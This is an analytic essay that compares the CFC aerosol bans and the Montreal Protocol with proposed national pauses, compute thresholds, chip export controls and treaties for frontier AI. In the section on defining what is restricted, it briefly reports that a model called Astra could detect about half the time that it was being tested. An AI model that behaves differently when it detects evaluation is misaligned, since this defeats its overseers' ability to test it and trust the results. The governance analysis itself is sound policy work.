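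The phase-out might not have lasted that long. Forecasts of ozone loss fell sharply in the early 1980s, and the administration opposed further controls. Until substitutes were ready, users of refrigerants and foam would have had good arguments for repeal. DuPont might have held back its investment because repeal was possible. DeSombre also doubts that the domestic market alone would have offered enough reward for the research.

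If the phase-out had survived, the dispute with Europe could have been worse than the one over sprays. The United States could have proposed a worldwide ban on all CFC uses without having to do anything more itself, while Europeans bought the replacements from DuPont. Europeans were already suspicious of DuPont in 1986, when it had no such products to sell. The phase-out would probably have led to an earlier treaty only if it had lasted until the ozone hole made European governments more willing to act.

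### Evidence that could decide between the views

Internal papers from DuPont and the Alliance for 1984–86 would be the most useful evidence, because they might show why managers expected new American rules. DeSombre's argument would be stronger if managers expected the EPA to act because it had already banned sprays, but the link with the aerosol ban would be weaker if they expected new rules mainly because of the lawsuit.

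American government papers from 1981–84 could show why the United States switched from supporting a general freeze to supporting an aerosol treaty. A memo recommending an aerosol treaty because American companies had already complied with the ban would support the view that the ban hindered agreement. British and French cabinet papers could show whether ministers saw the American ban as proof that CFCs could be replaced cheaply or as a commercial threat.

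A statistical test would need figures for each country's CFC use by product from about 1974. Researchers could then check whether companies that exported sprays to the United States gave up CFCs faster than others after the American import ban. But Auffhammer and colleagues could find no separate production figures before 1986 for any country except the United States. A handful of national bans within a few years would also be too small a sample to show whether countries copied one another or responded to the same scientific warning.

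### The effect before and after 1985

Until 1985 the aerosol ban probably made agreement on limits slightly harder. It let the Toronto Group make a proposal that required little of its own members, so the Community had good reason to distrust it. The damage was small, because there is no sign that either side would have accepted a better agreement. The Reagan administration did not want new limits at home, and the Community was protecting its factories.

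After 1985 the ban probably helped a little. The NRDC sued the EPA for abandoning the ban's second phase, and the resulting deadline made American companies and officials more willing to accept a treaty. The ozone hole and the renewed growth in CFC production mattered more, and the Clean Air Act could have created much of the same legal pressure without the ban.

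## National limits on AI as a first step: what carries over from the aerosol bans

Some writers want countries to restrict advanced AI at home first and then build a treaty on those restrictions. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory with the sole right to develop AI beyond a set level. They think this could begin with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries, which would then become the basis for a treaty.

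They cite CFCs as a precedent, but their short account goes straight from the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. It leaves out the national aerosol bans, the part of the history most like their own plan. *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, also presents Montreal as a model for AI.

Others doubt the comparison. In a thread on Tom Dlal's page at the Effective Altruism Forum, one comment calls ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few companies made CFCs in a few plants and could easily replace the chemicals. A reply points out that a handful of companies in one country make all the frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* notes that people who dismiss the ozone case mostly claim that substitutes for the chemicals already existed.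 That was true of hairspray in 1978 but not of refrigerators, so the comparison depends largely on whether substitutes exist for what an AI limit would restrict.

### Proposals and pauses in 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for an American moratorium. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would halt work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing used to build them. The halt would last until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, broadly AI that surpasses people in most fields.

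Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that Democrats then won both chambers in November. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. President Trump could still veto it. He has rejected calls for a slowdown, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

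Local votes against data centres are a weak counterpart to Oregon's aerosol ban. In a December speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to stop or limit new data centres. Landes gives a lower count, with about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passing, and says voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, whereas Oregon's legislators wrote their concern about ozone into the law. A town that turns away a data centre takes no position on how capable AI should be, and the company can build elsewhere.

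Companies have meanwhile paused some of their own work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He does want the law to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. In June he had asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

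### Substitutes

Companies could easily afford to stop using CFCs in sprays because propane and butane worked as propellants and cost less. The proposed substitute for more general AI is tool AI, which is restricted to narrow or non-autonomous tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict systems for medical imaging and fraud detection, and the laboratory they propose would work on narrow scientific problems first.

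Tool AI can substitute for a frontier model when the buyer knows the task in advance. A hospital that wants help reading scans does not need software that can also draft contracts. But many customers pay for a frontier model because it can handle tasks that nobody listed beforehand, or carry out a long job without supervision. Narrow tools could do some of this work, but someone would have to choose and connect them, which is part of what these customers are paying to avoid.

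Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs they mention "cannot compete with black box systems" that use more computing power. They compare their approach to unleaded petrol, which was less competitive until governments restricted leaded petrol. By that comparison, tool AI is more like DuPont's refrigerant HFC-134a than propane, because it would need restrictions on its competitors to find buyers.

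Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, suggests in effect that today's models could substitute for more powerful ones. Governments could stop companies from building more powerful models, and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do now. On this view, a pause would disrupt consumers less than the 1978 ban did, because nobody would lose a product they already had.

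That argument works well for existing products, but the limits would still hurt investors who have paid for expected progress and people whom better models might have helped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slower progress even though he writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. Nobody can dismiss a possible cure as negligible, the way American officials could dismiss the benefit of CFC hairspray.

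### Defining what is restricted

The early CFC laws covered gases that were "fully halogenated" and used as a "propellant". The chemical test worked well, but the propellant test let sprays of pure CFC stay on sale.

AI proposals also use both kinds of test. A count of training operations most resembles a chemical definition, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Hausenloy and colleagues say cloud-computing companies already track the size of training runs. In 2023 they suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2026 bill.

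The threshold goes out of date because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, whereas a tonne of CFC-12 destroyed as much ozone in 1986 as in 1974. If the amount of computing needed halved every year, a system that takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations today would fall below the bill's threshold within three years. The bill would let the head of the new department adjust the number annually, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs over time. But a lower threshold would cover more developers, including some doing narrow work.

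The bill defines superintelligence by what it can do, including whether it could destroy or disempower humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. Testing is also less reliable than it was for spray cans. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret.

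OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews, the company would set thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Because perplexity is measured on the finished model, it would not go out of date as training became more efficient. But a model can get better at carrying out tasks without getting better at predicting text, so perplexity could miss the abilities that matter most.

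Exemptions from AI limits would be harder to police than exemptions from the CFC bans were. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a new Anthropic rule that makes the company wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts. Under the CFC bans, companies had to prove to the FDA that a spray was essential. Even an outside agency like the FDA would struggle to classify AI research, since one experiment can make a model both more reliable and more useful. The Montreal Protocol later put time limits on exemptions and had an impartial technical body review them, and an AI law could do the same.

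### Leakage at home and abroad

After 1978, the growth in CFC use came from foam, cooling and solvents, and there was little sign of spray production moving abroad. Under a national AI limit, AI activity could both grow in uses the limit doesn't cover and move to other countries.

A national limit on large training runs would leave companies free to improve and sell their existing models. Anthropic disclosed its training delay to investors on 26 October and released two new models two weeks later, according to Tech Trenches. Companies could also keep using existing models for research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. A company could therefore come out of a training pause with better methods and make up some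 of the lost time.

Suppose large training runs account for half of AI progress, and a limit removes 90% of that half. If the other half doubled every year, progress would return to its old pace in about eleven months, compared with nine and a half years in the earlier CFC example with 7% growth. Nobody knows the real split, but unrestricted AI work is growing much faster than the foam market did.

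The Sanders–Casar bill tries to prevent this by also banning changes to existing systems above the threshold and restricting systems that could help create superintelligence. That is like regulating CFCs in foam and refrigeration from the start, which the United States did not attempt in 1978. Unless the bill makes exceptions, the ban on changes could backfire by preventing a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw.

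Leakage abroad is the bigger difference from CFCs. When Americans cut their use of CFCs, a French hairspray company gained nothing by using more, but an AI developer that is behind may see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a game-theory model in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The EPA could also stop CFC sprays at the border, but once a foreign developer has published an AI model for anyone to download, there is no shipment to seize.

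### How much time a pause would gain

World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 took ten years to return to its 1976 level. An American AI pause would probably gain much less time, because foreign developers are close behind. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

Suppose every American developer stops and Chinese developers continue. If L is the American lead in years and s is the speed of Chinese progress as a fraction of the previous American speed, then once the Chinese have caught up, the most advanced AI in the world is behind where it would have been by

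delay = L + (1 − s) × t,

where t is the number of years since the pause began. After two years the results are:

| Speed of Chinese progress | Delay with a six-month lead | Delay with a 12-month lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half the old American speed | 18 months | 24 months |
| The same | 6 months | 12 months |
| A quarter faster | None | 6 months |

If only the United States pauses and Chinese developers advance as fast as American developers did before, the pause delays frontier AI by the length of the American lead, and pausing for longer adds nothing. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, because their own progress would then slow, and shorter if investors and researchers move to China.

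The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that even "an extra year or two" to work on alignment (making models behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. In the middle row of the table, a national pause would provide at most a year. Amodei wants to widen the lead over China by restricting its access to advanced chips, which would help if it slowed Chinese developers.

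The benefit of a delay is also less certain to last with AI than it was with CFCs. The CFCs that companies did not make in 1980 never reached the stratosphere, even though production later recovered. A delay in AI prevents harm after the delay ends only if people have used the time to make the next systems safer. The years after the aerosol ban are a discouraging precedent, because DuPont stopped its research on substitutes once the threat of regulation faded.

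### Whether any developer gains from limits

DuPont came to support limits when it expected new American rules and wanted its foreign competitors to face them too. AI companies now make a similar argument. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 the company revised its safety rules to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay.

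DuPont also expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, because fewer companies could make the substitutes. No AI developer is in that position. A ceiling on AI capability would increase competition, because companies that are behind would catch up and the leaders' best models would become commodities. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas Anthropic has little to sell besides its models.

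Leading developers might still gain from rules that were too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The New Indian Express raises this possibility, citing the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Stock prices don't clearly show whether developers would gain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches.

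In 1977, cosmetics companies used a federal labelling rule to block a stricter one in Minnesota. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would stop states from setting stricter rules, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is some evidence that Amodei's position is not simply self-interested.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is less reassuring because it leaves the company to judge the evidence, as DuPont's 1975 promise to stop making CFCs did. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its safety work is good enough to end the current delay. It matters who can overrule AI companies if, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the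 societies that govern it.

### The 1980 freeze as a closer precedent

A pause on frontier AI resembles the freeze on CFC production that the EPA proposed in 1980 more than the aerosol ban. Like a pause, the freeze would have limited growth instead of removing a product from shops, and it covered uses with no ready substitute. It lapsed after industry opposition and a change of administration. The 1978 US aerosol ban came before a treaty, but a national AI pause would be a much harder first step toward one.

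The failed freeze still gave the NRDC grounds for the lawsuit that later pressured American companies and officials to accept a treaty. A national AI law could have the same effect even if its pause was short or never took place, as long as it required an agency to act on any danger it found and let outsiders sue the agency. The voluntary pauses of 2026 create no such obligation. The prospect of such lawsuits is a better reason to start with national law than the hope that a pause will hold for a decade, and it does not depend on tool AI being cheap.

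This route was slow for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol came seven years after the EPA's notice, whereas Amodei thinks American developers are six months to a year ahead of China.

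## Trade restrictions and an AI treaty: what carries over from Montreal

If Chinese developers are only months behind, an American limit on AI gains little time unless China accepts limits too. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by barring members from trading CFCs with those that ignored the limits. Members of an AI treaty could withhold advanced AI chips, which are harder to replace than CFCs were because very few countries can make them, while many could make CFCs. However, the United States already keeps its best chips from China without a treaty, so it has less left to withhold.

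### What members could withhold

| What members could refuse | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | American designers, chiefly Nvidia; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them | A buyer keeps the chips it already has |
| Chip-making machines | ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced; American and Japanese firms for others | Takes years to have its full effect |
| Cloud computing | Data-centre owners in many countries | Owners have to know who the real customer is |
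| Access to AI models | The developers | Nobody can recall a model once it is published for download |
| Markets for goods and services | Each importing government | Officials often can't tell whether a product involved AI |

The United States would need at least the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to enforce all of this, much as a CFC trade ban needed the European producers.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several plans, including the one most like Article 4, which Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023. Under that plan, an international body would certify countries that enforce its safety standards. Members would refuse goods from uncertified countries if they were made using AI, and could also stop selling chips to those countries.

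A ban on importing products made with AI would probably fail for the same reason as the proposed ban on products made with CFCs, which was that laboratories could find no trace of CFCs in some of them. A customs officer would have even less chance of showing that someone had used AI to design a car door. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects made in a few factories.

### What the treaty proposals say

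Most proposals would limit the computing used to train a model, but the limits vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, Trager and others 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest limit is 10,000 times the lowest. In early 1987 the ozone negotiators were discussing cuts in CFC use of between 20% and 95%. These would have left between 80% and 5% of use, so the highest limit was only 16 times the lowest.

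Several proposals reserve the largest training runs for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues would instead allow development above a threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developer's security and management, and could order a pause.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a treaty should end. The paper assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap training computation, while some countries outside the treaty could still develop frontier AI. It recommends three terms:

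- The treaty lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the cap.
- If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the treaty by two years or end it.
- A country can withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. If members could reliably keep chips from outsiders, the notice period could be longer.

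The ozone treaties allow withdrawal only after four years, with a year's notice. Finke puts the average Chinese lag behind American models at seven months, so a member that saw a rival cheating would have to keep obeying the cap for longer than its whole lead. But a shorter notice period would make it easier to leave for weaker reasons. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

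A fixed end date lets developers who expect the treaty to lapse spend its last year preparing for a burst of training. Auffhammer and colleagues found signs of something similar before 1987, when CFC producers may have raised output to secure a higher baseline.

Finke expects members to pressure outsiders to join but names no trade penalty. The recommended terms also set no minimum number of ratifications, which matters less if the two leading countries sign at the start. If they did not, a treaty could adapt Montreal's two-thirds rule by counting countries' shares of the world's advanced chips. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a cap before the other does, so in practice both would have to ratify.

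### Whether outsiders would lose more than members

In Scott Barrett's theory, a trade restriction works only if members are willing to impose it and outsiders would lose more from it than from joining the treaty. A first test is whether the restriction would hurt members less than outsiders.

American chip controls currently seem to pass that test. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% in a year. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), the company expected total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter, without assuming any data-centre computing sales in China.

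Export controls cost American chip companies little when other customers will buy the same chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) suggests that officials thought supply was tight. Exporters applying for a licence to sell certain chips to China had to show that the sales would not take factory capacity from American buyers, and they could ship to China at most half as much as they shipped to American customers. CFC producers in the early 1980s, by contrast, had too much capacity and too few buyers. If chip supply catches up with demand, the controls will cost American companies more.

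China's losses are harder to estimate because its companies can get around the controls by renting chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

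On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if it gives companies based in China or 21 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. So the rule mainly restricts large training runs.

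Suppose the rule stopped all foreign rentals when they made up a quarter of China's computing. The remaining capacity would have to grow by a third to make up the loss. That would take about five months if it doubled every year, or about eight and a half months if it grew by half every year. The loss would be serious but temporary, provided China could keep adding chips. How fast it can add them depends heavily on its own factories' output of advanced chips, which is the biggest uncertainty in this calculation.

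China can also retaliate against the United States for its controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until later that month. It could also restrict rare earth exports again. No country outside the Montreal Protocol had comparable means of retaliating against its members.

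Passing the first test is not enough, because China would join a treaty only if losing access to chips hurt it more than accepting limits on AI. Those limits could mean giving up economic growth and military strength. South Korea gave up much less when it joined the Montreal Protocol, because it could comply by changing refrigerants and solvents.

### Why controls on a rival work differently

Under Article 4, a country could end the restrictions by joining the protocol or showing that it met the limits. China cannot end the American chip controls that way. Under guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026), the licence requirement depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered. A Chinese company that trained only small, well-tested models would still need a licence.

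Suppose the treaty's limits would cost a country 10 and losing access to chips costs it 25:

| | Loss if it stays outside | Loss if it joins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chip restrictions end when it joins | 25 | 10 |
| Chip restrictions continue anyway | 25 | 35 |

In the first row the country gains 15 by joining. In the second it loses another 10 by joining, so harsher chip restrictions would never persuade it to join. They would only give it more reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken later threats.

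President Trump has suggested a different way for the restrictions to end, which would not require China to do anything in return. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

The November rule treats other countries a little more like Article 4 did. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. These governments can improve their position by stopping chips from reaching China, but the United States is not asking them to limit AI themselves.

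If members offered China chips in return for joining an AI treaty, China could later leave and keep the chips for years. CFC negotiators did not face this risk, because a country that left the Montreal Protocol would soon use up its imported CFCs. Members could reduce the risk by renting out computing, which the November rule restricts, instead of selling chips. A data centre can cut off a customer the same day.

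### Counting chips and checking models

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to the tonnes of CFCs that the ozone treaty limited. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which is the kind of record that treaty inspectors would need.

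But a fixed cap would allow more capable models as algorithms improved, just as a national threshold would. If the computing needed for a given model halved every year, then by the end of a five-year treaty the cap would allow models that would have needed 32 times the cap at the start. Miotti and Wasil would review their threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. The Montreal Protocol required one only every four years.

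Testing models directly would avoid this problem, but the tests are not good enough yet. Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A small change in a question's wording can alter the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance.

Cheating on an AI treaty would be harder to notice than cheating on CFCs was, because AI training leaves no gas in the air for scientists to measure. Chips also get past export controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said on social media in November that four Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. His post is weaker evidence than an official investigation would be.

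Finke also mentions a more ambitious idea, but does not rely on it. Members would hold electronic keys to one another's AI hardware, so any member could stop the others' training by withholding its key. This would deter cheating far better than annual reports, but governments would have to let a rival switch off some of their most valuable equipment.

### Sudden harm, military use and payments

A few countries could stay outside the ozone treaty without ruining it, because ozone damage grew with the total amount of CFCs released. With AI, one outsider with enough chips might build a dangerous system, so near-universal membership might not be enough. That risk would give members of an AI treaty a stronger reason to restrict trade than the ozone treaty's members had, since denying an outsider chips directly slows the development they fear.

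Agreement is harder when the restricted technology has military value. In the ozone talks, this mattered mainly for fire-fighting halons. Hospitals and armies use the same AI chips and often the same models, so an exemption for military work could cover almost anything. Inspectors could also learn a great deal about a rival's forces.

Governments have accepted inspections of dangerous military technology before. Finke points out that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to them because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments ready to negotiate a cap on AI would have a similar belief about AI, which leaves open how they would come to hold it.

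Payments would also have to work differently. The Multilateral Fund's budgets totalled $1.29 billion over nine years, roughly one day's revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business in late 2026, without adjusting for inflation. A fund of that size could not compensate China for giving up frontier AI. It might matter more to countries such as Indonesia or Brazil, which have less to give up. Instead of money, these countries might prefer access to computing and good models, which would cost other members little and would end if the recipients left the treaty.

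### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese talks on AI have not yet produced even a framework convention like the one signed in Vienna. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said its subject was the risks and benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

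Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

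Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they settled on minimum safety rules, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough and the Chinese account mentions no such rules. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle would be useful, but it would not limit how powerful the AI could be.

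The talks between the United States and China look more like the Washington meeting of 1977 than the Vienna conference of 1985, because the two countries have announced no shared data, joint scientific assessments or draft limits.

The incident channel could start to supply some of this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree which ones to share. A national reporting law would therefore be directly useful in the talks even if it did not limit AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, was less hopeful. He thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that current relations allow, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

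The ozone route may also be too slow. Thirty months passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, more than four times the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. Finke therefore proposes that members accept the cap at once and leave the conditions for lifting it until later, whereas the Vienna Convention postponed the limits themselves.

This would deal with the delay, but the Vienna Convention was easy to sign because it required no cuts. Under Finke's version, governments would have to accept the hardest term first, before they had built any trust by working together.

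### The case for keeping the comparison

The ozone case can be useful even if AI is a harder problem. Finke calls AI far more dangerous and faster-moving than ozone depletion, but borrows the Vienna Convention's idea of signing before every question has an answer. Nobody can yet say what would make advanced AI safe enough to resume development. Governments faced similar uncertainty in 1985, when nobody knew how much CFC the atmosphere could take, but they still created a process for deciding.

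Finke's survey of eight earlier treaties offers another reason to study how the ozone treaties kept their members, as well as how arms treaties verified compliance. No country has withdrawn from either ozone treaty, whereas North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Cheap CFC substitutes probably explain much of this difference, so it does not show that an AI treaty written the same way would last.

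Article 4's exemption for countries that met the limits without joining the Protocol may be the easiest part to reuse. The United States could offer chip licences to Chinese data centres that accepted inspections and a cap on training runs, without either government signing a treaty. The January 2026 rule already sets conditions on buyers' conduct, including checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Adding a condition on the size of training runs would give Chinese companies a reason to accept limits, which the present controls do not.
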